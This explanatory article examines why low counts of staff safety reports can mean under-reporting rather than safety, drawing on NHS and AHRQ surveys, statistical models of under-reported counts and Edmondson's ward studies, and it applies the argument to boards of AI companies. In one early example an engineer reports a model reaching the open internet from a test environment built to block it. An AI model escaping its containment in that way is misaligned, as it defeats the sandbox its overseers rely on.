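# The inversion problem in reading staff safety-report volumes as a risk signal

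## What the inversion problem is

The inversion problem is that a low number of safety reports from staff can mean either that an organization has few hazards or that staff are not reporting the hazards they see. A board that uses the number of reports to measure danger may therefore judge a department with few reports to be safer than others when it may be more dangerous. Most research on the problem comes from hospitals, but it can arise wherever directors depend on workers to tell them what is going wrong.

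A staff safety report is any record that a worker files inside the organization about a safety matter, either an incident report or a concern. An incident report describes a specific event that caused harm, or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. For example, a nurse might report giving a patient twice the prescribed dose, or an engineer at an AI company might report that a model reached the open internet from a test environment meant to block it. A concern is about a decision, practice or risk rather than a single event. The same nurse might write that the ward has too few people on night shifts to double-check doses, and the engineer might write that the release date leaves no time to finish the safety tests.

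Incident reports can far outnumber concerns. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) lists 804,069 patient safety incidents for the first three months of 2026. These are unexpected or unintended events that harmed patients or could have. It lists 9,230 risks, the closest category to concerns, or about one for every 87 incidents. A director who sees only a combined total is in practice watching incidents, and a concern about a management decision would hardly change that total.

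### Report counts as a risk indicator

*Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) defines a key risk indicator as a metric that gives an early signal of increasing risk. Its authors wrote it for COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. In one example, a chain of buffet restaurants watches gasoline prices because families who spend more at the pump eat out less. Management sets an alert threshold in advance, which is the level of the indicator that will trigger action.

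A later COSO paper, *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), describes a chief risk officer who built a red, yellow and green dashboard, with a threshold for each color and an agreed escalation to the board whenever a color changed. The paper also lists incident trends among the data that organizations can use to trigger a reassessment of a risk. So a board that puts staff safety reports on its dashboard is following fairly ordinary advice.

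Dashboard warning lights usually treat a higher number as worse. That rule works for gasoline prices, which don't depend on how an organization treats its staff, but the number of safety reports does. It depends on both the hazard rate and the reporting propensity. The hazard rate is the number of reportable events or problems per unit of activity, whether or not anyone reports them. Reporting propensity is the probability that someone notices a reportable event and then reports it. If fear spreads through a department, propensity falls, the count falls with it, and the light stays green.

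A threshold can make this worse by giving managers a reason to want a low number. Luttenton and colleagues describe something similar with the risk scores that executives assign to their own areas. No leader wants to have a high score, so teams negotiate the inputs until the risk moves out of the red corner of the chart, even though the exposure hasn't changed. A report count is probably easier to lower than a risk score, since a manager only has to make filing unpleasant.

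The ambiguity remains in a reporting rate, which is the number of reports divided by a measure of size or activity, such as staff or bed days (one bed day is one hospital bed occupied for one day). NHS England found rates from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days in early 2026 among English acute hospital trusts, the organizations that run general hospitals. A director of the trust at 9 cannot tell from that rate alone whether it is a good sign. An observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the reports received by the number predicted from comparable organizations, would show how unusual the trust's number of reports is, but not why.

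### Rising and falling counts

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, described this problem in a blog post for the Society of Hospital Medicine about ten years into the American patient safety movement. When he visited hospitals to give talks, his hosts often showed him their reporting trends. They said their hospitals were getting safer whether the counts had gone up or down, explaining a rise by the reporting culture they had built and a fall by fewer errors.

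Wachter concluded that "we have no idea which one is true". His own hospital received about 20,000 reports a year, and he guessed that full reporting would produce at least 100,000, which would mean that staff reported at most one in five events. The chief medical officer of the University HealthSystem Consortium, which ran a shared reporting system for 70 institutions, wrote a long rebuttal to his post. The officer defended the reports as a way to find clusters of similar events and fix their underlying causes, but conceded that rates are unreliable in these systems, one of the few points on which the two agreed.

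NHS England now warns beside its official figures that a low recording rate may reflect under-recording rather than a safe environment, and that a high rate may reflect a more open culture rather than an unsafe one. The number of recorded events has risen year on year, and NHS England thinks better recording is the likely reason.

A low count of reports does not necessarily mean that few incidents occurred. By the end of March 2026, 3,997 general practices in England had registered with the national recording service, but only 573 practices recorded at least one incident during that quarter. Some of the others very likely had incidents that they did not record.

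The Scottish Government's *Safety Checklist*, a booklet for board members of NHS Scotland, makes a much stronger claim than NHS England's warning. It says that a good board understands that high reporting indicates an open and fair culture. A board should not base an alarm on a count that is ambiguous in both directions, but if a high count reliably means openness, the board can keep the alarm and have low counts trigger it instead of high ones.

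Research on hospital wards gives the Scottish reading some support, since better-led wards recorded more errors. But staff can also file many reports because many things go wrong on their ward, or because they are angry. A critical care nurse commenting on Wachter's post wrote that colleagues would say "That's an incident report" after a run-in with an intern, often hoping someone would be disciplined.

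An independent count would settle the matter in a given organization. This is an estimate of how many events occurred that does not depend on staff choosing to report, and the standard example is a review of patient records. Few boards have one available, and the more common substitute is to ask staff about the reporting climate.

### How surveys measure safety culture

Safety culture is an organization's shared beliefs and habits about safety. Researchers and regulators usually measure it with staff surveys, and much of the evidence from hospitals comes from two such surveys.

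The NHS Staff Survey has run every year since 2003. In autumn 2025 it went to more than 1.5 million employees in England, and 766,285 replied, according to the NHS national briefing (2026). Several of its statements are directly about reporting. The shares below are for staff of NHS trusts.

| Statement | Staff who agreed |
|---|---|
| The organization encourages staff to report errors, near misses or incidents | 86% |
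| It treats staff involved in them fairly | 59% |
| It acts on reports so that the same thing does not happen again | 67% |
| Staff receive feedback about changes made in response | 61% |
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 71% |
| I am confident the organization would address such a concern | 55% |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me here | 60% |
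| I am confident the organization would address what I raised | 48% |

The widest gap is between the first two rows. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a British charity, interprets it as a disconnect between what organizations tell staff about reporting and how staff expect to be treated if they report. That seems right, although the 41% who did not agree that treatment is fair include people with no opinion either way, so the figure overstates how many expect unfair treatment after an error.

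The survey also includes a question that comes closer to measuring the hazard rate. About 34% of staff said that in the past month they had seen an error, near miss or incident that could have hurt someone, and the share has barely changed since the NHS first asked in 2022. Recorded events have kept rising over the same period, so more reporting is a more likely explanation than more danger. This inference is loose because a nurse who saw one event gives the same answer as a nurse who saw ten.

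The American counterpart is the *SOPS Hospital Survey*, part of the Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ released the first version in 2004 and the current one, which groups 32 questions into ten measures, in 2019. The measures include teamwork, staffing, response to error and communication. Staff say, for instance, whether a report in their unit feels like a write-up of the person rather than the problem, and how often colleagues are afraid to ask questions when something does not seem right.

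One of the ten measures is about reporting. Staff estimate how often their unit reports mistakes that were caught before reaching the patient, and how often it reports mistakes that reached the patient and could have caused harm but did not. Staff are in a position to know this, so their answers give a rough estimate of the unit's propensity to report near misses. The measure also complicates studies that compare culture scores with report counts, because units that report a lot will tend to score well on it for that reason alone. Outside the ten measures, AHRQ also asks how many events the respondent reported in the past 12 months. The answer is a small-scale report count and has the same ambiguity as other report counts.

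The latest results listed in AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, from 2024, cover 445 hospitals and more than 280,000 staff. The hospitals volunteered, and AHRQ warns that they do not represent all US hospitals. The weak area, how hospitals respond to mistakes, is similar to the one in England. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* reports that only 64% of respondents gave favorable answers about it, while more than 80% said staff work together as an effective team.

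Survey scores also leave out staff who don't respond. Half of the NHS staff who received the 2025 questionnaire did not return it, and workers too tired or wary to file a report may not fill in a survey either. The American form has questions about job, unit and length of service, and the answers could be enough to identify someone in a small team.

### Why staff do not report

In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason listed the main disincentives to reporting as extra work, scepticism, perhaps a wish to forget the incident, and above all a lack of trust that brings fear of reprisals. Reason put fear first because people who report incidents are often admitting their own mistakes. The person best placed to describe a medication error is frequently the one who made it, and even a witness has to consider whether a report will harm a colleague. Disciplining one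 person after a report can stop others from reporting.

Futility reduces reporting more slowly, as staff who file reports and hear nothing back learn that it is a waste of effort. Wachter cited a study in which about one in four US hospitals did not distribute incident reports to their leaders or managers. In England, as the table shows, more staff feel safe to speak up than expect anything to come of it. A board's promise of protection will do little for staff who were never afraid but stopped expecting an answer.

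Lack of time is another cause of underreporting. Wachter estimated that the average report took about 20 minutes to fill in at his hospital. The critical care nurse who replied to him estimated that reporting every near miss would take an hour of each twelve-hour shift. Lack of time makes the counts especially hard to interpret, because an understaffed ward is likely to have more hazards and less time to report them.

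Finally, people do not report what they do not recognize as an event. Definitions tend to be broad, and AHRQ counts any healthcare-related error, mistake or incident, whether or not it harmed the patient. Workers differ on what counts as an event. Another reader of Wachter's post pointed out that hospital accreditors considered an operation over when the skin was closed, while surgeons considered it over when the patient left the operating room. A sponge found between those two moments is a reportable event only under the accreditors' definition.

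Suppression is low reporting propensity that comes from fear, futility, pressure or obstruction. A surgeon who honestly sees nothing to report has the same effect on the count, though this is not suppression, and a board that looks only at the total cannot tell the two apart.

### Boards of AI companies

Directors of AI companies face this problem because they are too far from the work to see most hazards themselves. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of the most advanced models set key risk indicators with thresholds, and that the board oversee how senior managers handle risk. Its example of an indicator is a model's performance on specific tasks, and a higher score on a dangerous task does indicate more risk. Some directors now also receive staff safety reports, in certain cases because the law requires it. A director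 used to indicators that rise with risk could easily read a falling report count as good news.

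## Why a count alone cannot separate safety from suppression

The number of reports that a board should expect over some period is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = activity × hazard rate × reporting propensity

Suppose a ward has 1,000 bed days in a quarter, 12 reportable events per 1,000 bed days, and staff who report one event in three. The board should expect 4 reports. It usually knows the number of bed days and the number of reports, so it can calculate the reporting rate, here 4 per 1,000 bed days. But that rate is the hazard rate multiplied by the propensity to report, and infinitely many combinations of the two give the same result. A hazard rate of 4 per 1,000 bed days with full reporting would produce it, and so would a hazard rate of 40 if staff reported one event in ten.

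Statisticians who study under-reported counts usually assume that events follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how a count of independent events varies around its average, and that people report each event independently with some fixed probability. The reports then follow a Poisson distribution too, with an average equal to the event rate multiplied by that probability. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, note that full reporting is always one of the valid solutions. So nobody can use the counts alone to refute a manager's claim that staff report everything.

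### Three states and one count

Consider three states that a ward could be in. To keep the numbers simple, staff in an open ward report every event.

| State | Average events per quarter | Share that staff report | Expected reports | Probability of exactly 4 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous and open | 12 | All | 12 | 0.005 |
| Safe and open | 4 | All | 4 | 0.195 |
| Hazardous and silent | 12 | One in three | 4 | 0.195 |

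The last column comes from the Poisson formula, which gives the probability of seeing exactly k reports when m are expected as e^(−m) × m^k / k!. For k = 4, this is about 0.005 when m = 12 and about 0.195 when m = 4.

A board that sees 4 reports can nearly rule out the hazardous and open state, which would produce that count about once in 200 quarters. The count doesn't help it tell the other two states apart, because both produce 4 reports equally often. If the board began by giving a 50% chance to safe and open and 25% to each of the hazardous states, those chances become about 66% for safe and open, 33% for hazardous and silent, and 1% for hazardous and open. The odds of safe and open against hazardous and silent are still two to one.

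The low count is somewhat reassuring because it reduces the total chance that the ward is hazardous from 50% to 34%. But that entire reduction comes from ruling out a hazardous ward where staff would have reported the problems. The low count would not reassure a board that already believed staff on hazardous wards always stay silent.

Waiting for more data doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Over a full year the expected counts are 48, 16 and 16, so a count of 16 rules out the hazardous and open state more firmly but still fits the other two equally well. In a silent ward, a quarter with few reports also doesn't mean fewer unreported events. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) uses the fact that, for a given event rate and reporting probability, the number of unreported events does not depend on the number reported. The hazardous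 and silent ward therefore averages 8 unreported events a quarter, whether staff file 2 reports or 7.

Reversing the board's alarm does not solve the problem either. An alarm at 8 or more reports would go off in about 91% of quarters in the hazardous and open state and 5% in each of the others, so it would nearly always miss the silent ward. An alarm at fewer than 8 reports would go off in 95% of quarters in the silent ward, but just as often in the safe one.

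### When more danger goes with fewer reports

So far the count is only ambiguous. For it to point the wrong way, more hazardous organizations would have to file fewer reports on average. The condition for this is easiest to see in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Write h for the log of the hazard rate, p for the log of the propensity and r for the log of the reporting rate, so that r = h + p. Then, across organizations,

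cov(r, h) = var(h) + cov(h, p)

The covariance on the left is negative if reporting rates fall as hazards rise. The var(h) term is always positive because, other things equal, more hazards mean more reports. The indicator therefore inverts only if cov(h, p) is below −var(h). This means an organization with 10% more hazards than another must, on average, have a reporting propensity at least roughly 10% lower, so it isn't enough for staff in dangerous places to be somewhat more afraid.

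The covariance of h and p is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A correlation cannot go below −1, so the condition can hold only if p has a larger standard deviation than h, meaning that propensity varies more between organizations than hazards do.

For example, suppose h has a standard deviation of 0.3, p has a standard deviation of 0.7, and their correlation is −0.5. An organization one standard deviation above typical in h has about 35% more hazards, and one that is one standard deviation above typical in p has about twice the propensity. The covariance of h and p is −0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.105, so cov(r, h) is 0.09 − 0.105 = −0.015 and cov(r, p) is 0.49 − 0.105 = 0.385. The variance of r is 0.09 + 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.37. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about −0.08 between reporting rate and hazards, and about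 0.90 between reporting rate and propensity.

Ranking these organizations by reporting rate would mostly rank them by how willing their staff are to report, and would give almost no information about harm. Willingness to report accounts for about 82% of the variation in reporting rates, and hazards on their own account for less than 1%. Comparisons between English hospitals, such as *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), broadly fit this prediction.

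The inversion in this example is very slight, and it depends on how strongly fear goes with danger. With the same two standard deviations:

| Correlation between hazards and propensity | Reporting rate and hazards | Reporting rate and propensity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| −0.3 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| −0.5 | −0.08 | 0.90 |
| −0.9 | −0.73 | 0.96 |

Treating low reporting as a danger sign in itself would work well only in the last row. In the middle rows, a board would do badly whether it treated low or high reporting as the danger sign. If the two standard deviations were swapped, so that hazards varied more than propensity, the reporting rate would correlate 0.90 with hazards even when the correlation between hazards and propensity was −0.5. The ordinary dashboard, which treats high reporting as the danger sign, would then work.

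These standard deviations are only illustrative, and the model is approximate because a propensity cannot exceed 1. But a wide spread in propensity seems plausible, because the highest reporting rate that NHS England found among acute trusts was about fourteen times the lowest, and it seems unlikely that one general hospital has fourteen times the hazards of another.

### Reading a trend

Comparing an organization with its own past avoids part of the problem. If staff report one hazard in five every year, a 25% fall in reports means a 25% fall in hazards, even if the board doesn't know the one-in-five figure.

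This works only if the propensity to report and the definition of a reportable event have not changed, and the board has a sound measure of activity. The counts must also be large enough that chance does not explain the change. If a ward expects 4 reports a quarter, about 96% of its quarterly counts will fall between 1 and 8 even if nothing has changed.

A new reporting form can suddenly change the number of reports. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department where reports per visit rose after such a change. The researchers could not say how much of the rise came from a better safety culture and how much from easier access to the system. Either would have made staff more likely to report, so neither explanation implies that patients were in more danger.

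Campaigns can have larger effects. Clegg, West and Anderson (2018), in *Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation*, followed six American clinics whose staff received an hour of training, a one-page anonymous form and monthly feedback comparing them with their peers. Reports rose tenfold, peaking in the first month. They fell abruptly when the feedback stopped after 15 months, and were back at the starting level 16 months later. Patient safety had surely not worsened tenfold and then recovered, but a director who didn't know about the campaign would have found the rise alarming and the fall reassuring. The researchers also tracked 18 similar clinics that had no campaign. A board that changes reporting in only some departments can likewise compare them with the rest. If it changes reporting everywhere, it should treat the counts before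 and after the change as separate series.

Dismissals, by contrast, probably lower the propensity to report. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, promptly reported her own fatal medication error, lost her job eight days later, and was convicted of two felonies in 2022. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at another hospital about the case. All of them thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors, and some had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Eight interviews are good evidence of how a dismissal could lower propensity, but they cannot show by how much, and the researchers did not count reports.

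Staff's propensity to report can also drift without any event that the board could mark on its chart. Macrae (2015) observes in *The problem with incident reporting* that reports of a particular problem may decline because people got used to it, grew tired of reporting it or stopped noticing it.

Policing provides the clearest example of reports falling while danger rises. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, studied 13 large American cities after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Gunshots rose sharply while 911 calls fell, so anyone judging danger by the calls alone would have concluded that these cities were getting safer. The researchers also had counts of gunshots detected by acoustic sensors, and a 2021 version of the study divided police-related calls by those counts to separate willingness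 to call from the amount of crime. The ratio is imperfect, since people call the police about much more than shootings, but a separate national survey also found that crime victims had become less likely to report because they mistrusted the police.

### Surveillance bias

Propensity depends on noticing events as well as on reporting them. If staff notice 60% of events and report half of those, propensity is 30%. If the organization then installs better monitoring and staff notice 90%, propensity rises to 45% and the number of reports goes up by half, although hazards are the same and staff are no more willing to speak.

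A department may have few safety reports because nobody there is looking for problems. This is surveillance bias, which *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines as a difference in how often a condition appears that comes from changes in detection rather than in the actual risk. Unlike suppression, it can occur without anyone being afraid to report.

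Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, measured how large the effect might be for blood clots after surgery, which many hospitals publish as a measure of quality. They used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and found 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and found 13.5 clots, after adjustment for patient risk.

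Doctors may order more scans where more patients have symptoms, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. But hospitals with higher quality scores, based on factors such as size and accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with lower scores (95.5% against 93.3%) and still recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). More thorough checking for clots explains this better than worse care does, though large hospitals' patients may also be sicker in ways the adjustment missed.

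Public records of AI failures have a similar weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues disclosed failures of AI agents. Its largest source is one independent research site, and companies with well-developed disclosure programs are more visible in it. Because its counts depend on who publishes, nobody can use them to work out how often agents fail or which company's agents are riskiest.

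Macrae points out that airlines exploit this bias. When they highlight a troubling problem, more people notice it and its precursors, and the extra reports help investigators understand it. Such a campaign makes the trend in report counts unreliable, but a safety team may reasonably accept that in exchange for the extra information.

### What happens when the count becomes a target

If the board tells the manager of the hazardous and open ward to cut its reports from 12 to 4, the manager can remove two-thirds of the hazards or discourage staff from filing two-thirds of the reports. Discouraging reports is usually easier. The ward then becomes hazardous and silent, but the board sees the same 4 reports it would see if the ward had become safer.

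Managers need not threaten anyone to do this, because they can also stop looking. An expert whom MJA InSight (2013) interviewed about the blood clot study warned of a perverse incentive for hospitals: "don't look for VTEs and you won't find them". (VTE, or venous thromboembolism, is the medical name for these clots.)

A target for more reports avoids this incentive but encourages staff to report trivial matters. The safe and open ward can reach 12 by adding 8 such reports, and its count then looks like a dangerous ward's. Macrae criticizes hospitals for celebrating large numbers of reports and aiming for ever-higher rates. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system at the time were falls, which Macrae thought hospitals could record better by other means. Many reports of the same kind of event may suggest that a hospital regularly reports problems but often fails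 to fix them. Airline safety investigators, by contrast, worry that too many reports will bury the important ones.

A high target also adds a third unknown to the model, because staff file some reports without a reportable event. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which studies how to detect systemic harms from individual complaints, explicitly allows for false reports. To infer how common a harm is, its method requires estimates or assumptions about how often people report when the harm has occurred and how often they report when it hasn't.

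Pham, Girard and Pronovost, in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, recommend judging a reporting system by the changes it leads to rather than the number of events reported. Managers could also game that measure by making trivial changes, but it would at least not reward them when staff don't report problems.

### Data that would separate the two factors

Extra data help only if they provide separate information about hazards or about the propensity to report. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) show in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* that the observed counts are equally likely under all combinations of event rate and reporting probability that have the same product. In simulations by Bradshaw and Blei, more observations made the estimate of this product arbitrarily precise, but uncertainty about the reporting probability remained.

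Bradshaw and Blei separated changes in the number of assaults from changes in reporting by using a national crime survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. They applied it to the sexual assaults that 1,973 American colleges reported between 2014 and 2019. Reports rose by nearly 50% up to 2018, while student numbers barely changed. They attributed most of the rise to increased reporting, estimating that the share of assaults reported rose from 17.3% to 24.2% while the number of assaults stayed at 2.6 to 2.8 per 1,000 students. In 2019 Randolph College had 4 reports and the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus had 5, but their estimated reporting rates were 53% and 14%. Dividing by those rates gives roughly 8 assaults at Randolph and 36 at Columbia.

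These estimates depend on the accuracy of the survey, and the estimated levels shift considerably if it misses more assaults than the model assumes. The model was tested by predicting held-back reports, but a model with the wrong overall reporting rate can pass that test if the product of that rate and the estimated number of assaults is right.

If some places or categories have complete reporting, fixing their reporting propensity at 1 lets the model estimate it for the rest. Stoner and colleagues had no complete local counts of tuberculosis in Brazil, so they relied on outside estimates that the country detected 84% to 91% of cases. An AI company might have complete counts of certain events that its systems log automatically.

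A variable that affects reporting but not hazards, or hazards but not reporting, can in principle separate the two. Stoner and colleagues used unemployment and crowding to predict tuberculosis, and the speed of treatment to predict how well local health services detected it. The researcher has to decide which factor each variable affects, because this can't be determined from the counts. That is hard in workplaces, where heavy workloads and bad managers are likely to affect both hazards and reporting.

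Even a correct choice may not be enough. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations in which one variable drove the hazards and an unrelated one drove reporting. They could not reliably tell whether the effect on reporting was positive or negative, no matter how strong the true effect was, and few companies have even 50 comparable departments.

Infections cause further infections, so each week's cases depend on the previous week's, and missing reports weaken that link in a predictable way. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025) show in *Modelling Under-Reported Data* that this known pattern over time can reveal the reporting probability, although fairly small changes to the model can remove the solution. Most safety incidents have no comparable pattern. Slater and Bebeziqi also found that dividing reported cases by the true reporting probability does not recover how fast a disease spreads. A board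 that made the same correction would get the right number of events on average, but with a lot of added noise. For the hazardous and silent ward, the corrected figure would average 12 with a standard deviation of 6, compared with about 3.5 for the true number of events.

Ecologists count the same animals at a site several times and use the variation between counts to estimate how many they miss. If 12 animals live there and an observer has a one-in-three chance of spotting each, the counts will vary around 4. If 4 live there and the observer always sees them all, every count will be 4. *spAbundance* (2023), a software package for such surveys, requires repeat visits to at least some sites. *Two-Stage Estimation of Population Abundance with Robust Inference under Interacting Survey Protocols* (2026) warns that these models can be badly biased when data are sparse or do not follow the assumed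 distribution. A company could send several inspectors to list the hazards in one laboratory, but it could not use quarterly incident reports as repeat counts because each quarter brings new events.

Capture-recapture uses a second list of events to estimate how many happened in total. Suppose staff filed 4 reports and an automated log caught 6 events, 2 of which staff had also reported. Staff reported a third of the logged events, so their 4 reports suggest about 12 events in total. In a safe and open ward, staff would have reported every logged event. Hospitals can use a review of patient records as the second list. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash records, cites a review of the two assumptions that fail most often, which are that the lists are independent and that every event is equally easy to catch. If serious events tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is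 too large and the estimated total too low. An overlap of only 2 events also makes any estimate very unreliable.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to estimate reporting rates without a second source. When several residents tell New York City about the same fallen tree, the first report establishes that the problem exists, and the later ones show how readily people report it. The estimated reporting rate is the number of later reports divided by the total time in which they could have arrived. For example, 20 later reports over a combined 100 days would mean one report every five days. At that rate, a problem lasting ten days would have about a 14% chance of never being reported.

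Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to more than 200,000 requests about street trees and found that people in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as people in Queens. They also proved that the method cannot work if the city discards duplicate reports. Companies that merge duplicates should therefore record how many people filed each report.

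The method would be harder to apply to staff. City residents mostly don't know who else has called, whereas a nurse who hears that a colleague has already filed a report has little reason to file another. Many incidents are also brief and have only one witness. And if everyone on a team is too afraid to report a certain kind of event, there will be no duplicates to count.

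## Studies of hospital wards

Wards in the same hospital usually share a reporting system but can have very different managers, so comparing them can show how managers affect the number of reports. In the best-known comparison, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), wards with better leadership and teamwork had more drug errors, although Edmondson had expected fewer.

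In *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from her 2023 book, Amy Edmondson recalls that the idea for her hospital research as a doctoral student came from aviation. In a NASA flight simulator, tired crews had made fewer errors as teams than rested crews, apparently because the tired crews had just spent several days flying together. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical error, wondered whether teamwork helped in hospitals too, so Edmondson joined a larger project that was trying to measure how often medication errors happen.

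### Eight wards in two hospitals

Edmondson studied eight randomly selected wards in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts and talking to staff on the wards every day, and by collecting confidential written reports. They counted both errors that harmed a patient and errors that could have.

The paper opens with one such error. After heart surgery, a patient was attached to a bag of lidocaine, a drug for irregular heartbeats, instead of heparin, which prevents clots. An evening nurse noticed the error more than 24 hours after the patient's admission, by which time at least six professionals had been responsible for the patient. If no one had noticed, or if the nurse had quietly changed the bag, the error might never have been counted.

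Edmondson sent a questionnaire, based on one for cockpit crews, to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 returned it. The wards' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. The rates were higher where staff thought better of their nurse manager, the nurse in charge of the ward:

| Average staff rating | Correlation with detected error rate |
|---|---|
| Nurse manager's coaching | 0.74 |
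| Nurse manager's direction setting | 0.74 |
| Quality of relationships on the ward | 0.74 |
| Performance of the ward | 0.76 |

These are rank correlations, which would equal 1 if both measures put the eight wards in the same order. A dashboard that treated more errors as worse would have flagged mainly the wards that staff considered well run.

### More errors or more openness

One possible explanation was that the hospitals gave their sickest patients to their best teams, but the relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for severity of illness. The investigators had also recorded drug harm that involved no human error, such as a reaction caused by an unknown allergy. If better-led wards had frailer patients or watched more closely for every kind of drug harm, this harm should have been recorded more often there too. It was unrelated to the ward ratings that Edmondson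 tested.

The two main remaining explanations are that staff on better-led wards may have made more errors or may have disclosed more of them. The strongest evidence for the second is in a note to the paper, where Edmondson divides the errors by how investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the nurse manager's coaching. For errors that investigators also found by reviewing charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. The corresponding figures for direction setting were 0.76 and 0.41.

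A reviewer can find an error in a chart even if nobody on the ward wants to discuss it. If well-coached staff made more errors, reviewers should have found more errors in their charts too. Instead, good coaching was associated mainly with errors that investigators could learn of only if someone told them, as would be expected if well-coached staff were more willing to report errors.

Chance could explain the gap between the correlations of 0.31 and 0.79. With only eight wards, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8 could plausibly have produced the observed 0.31. The charts are also not fully independent of a ward's climate, because the same staff write them, and a nurse who is afraid to report an error may leave it out of the notes too.

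Edmondson also had a second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey, observe and interview staff on each of the eight wards and rank the wards by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking largely matched the order of the error rates. On the most open ward, the nurse manager considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. On the most authoritarian ward, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* quotes a nurse from one of the two wards with the most reported mistakes as saying that because the drugs are so toxic, "you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager".

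The ranking is useful because it doesn't depend on who returned the questionnaire. But it measures only openness, and staff on an open ward could also make more errors.

Later accounts make the findings sound neater than they were. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes an almost direct linear relationship between openness and detected errors. In the 2023 extract, Edmondson calls the observer's ranking "nearly perfectly correlated" with the error rates, and says the rates were also higher where staff agreed that a mistake would not be held against them. In the original paper, one ward was "noticeably out of place" in the ranking. The error rate had a correlation of only 0.44 with the survey item about mistakes and 0.55 with a score for willingness to report. Neither correlation was statistically significant, although these two survey measures are the closest to the proposed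 explanation.

Edmondson wrote in her 1996 paper that "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors" and that separating them is not feasible in most real organizations. She suspected that open, well-coordinated wards make fewer errors, but called this speculation that her data could not directly support. She claimed more firmly that staff's willingness to report varies with how open they think their leaders are.

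Better-led wards also intercepted more errors before they reached a patient. Some of the difference in detected errors may therefore have arisen because staff noticed more errors, not only because they were less afraid to speak up. Both would raise reporting propensity, but a board trying to improve it would need to know which was lacking.

### Psychological safety

Edmondson later used the term psychological safety for what she thought separated these wards. It is a shared belief that people can admit a mistake, ask for help or question a colleague without being humiliated or punished. She didn't use the term in her 1996 paper, but she discussed how safe staff think it is to talk about mistakes on their ward. She also proposed that the manager's behavior creates a climate of openness or fear that then reinforces itself.

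If Edmondson's explanation was right, the larger project was undercounting errors on the wards where people were most afraid, because it relied partly on reports to measure them. According to Edmondson, Leape was at first extremely skeptical.

Harvard Magazine reports that Edmondson saw openness as a characteristic of small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, rather than of whole hospitals. Managers of the more punitive wards tended to wear business suits, while those of the more open wards often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. A hospital's total could therefore hide the difference between an open ward that reports most of its errors and one where frightened staff report hardly any.

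### Wards where good habits went with fewer reports

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, studied many more wards than Edmondson and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict hers. They surveyed nurses on 78 wards of ten Catholic hospitals in the United States, and 1,033 of 2,043 replied. They then counted the medication errors each ward reported to its hospital's incident system over the next six months, an average of 12 per ward.

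The main measure was safety organizing, a set of habits that nurses rated by answering nine questions on a seven-point scale. The questions covered, for instance, whether nurses discuss what to look out for when handing over a patient, and whether they talk about mistakes and how to learn from them. Two further questions, on whether the nurse manager was fair and acted with integrity, measured trust in the manager.

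Wards with more safety organizing reported fewer errors, after adjustment for differences such as the number of beds, the type of ward and the number of patients per nurse. A ward one standard deviation above average in safety organizing would report an estimated 11% fewer errors than an average ward. But one standard deviation more trust in the manager was associated with about 16% more reported errors. Trust is closer than safety organizing to what Edmondson measured, and its association with reported errors is in the same direction as the one she found.

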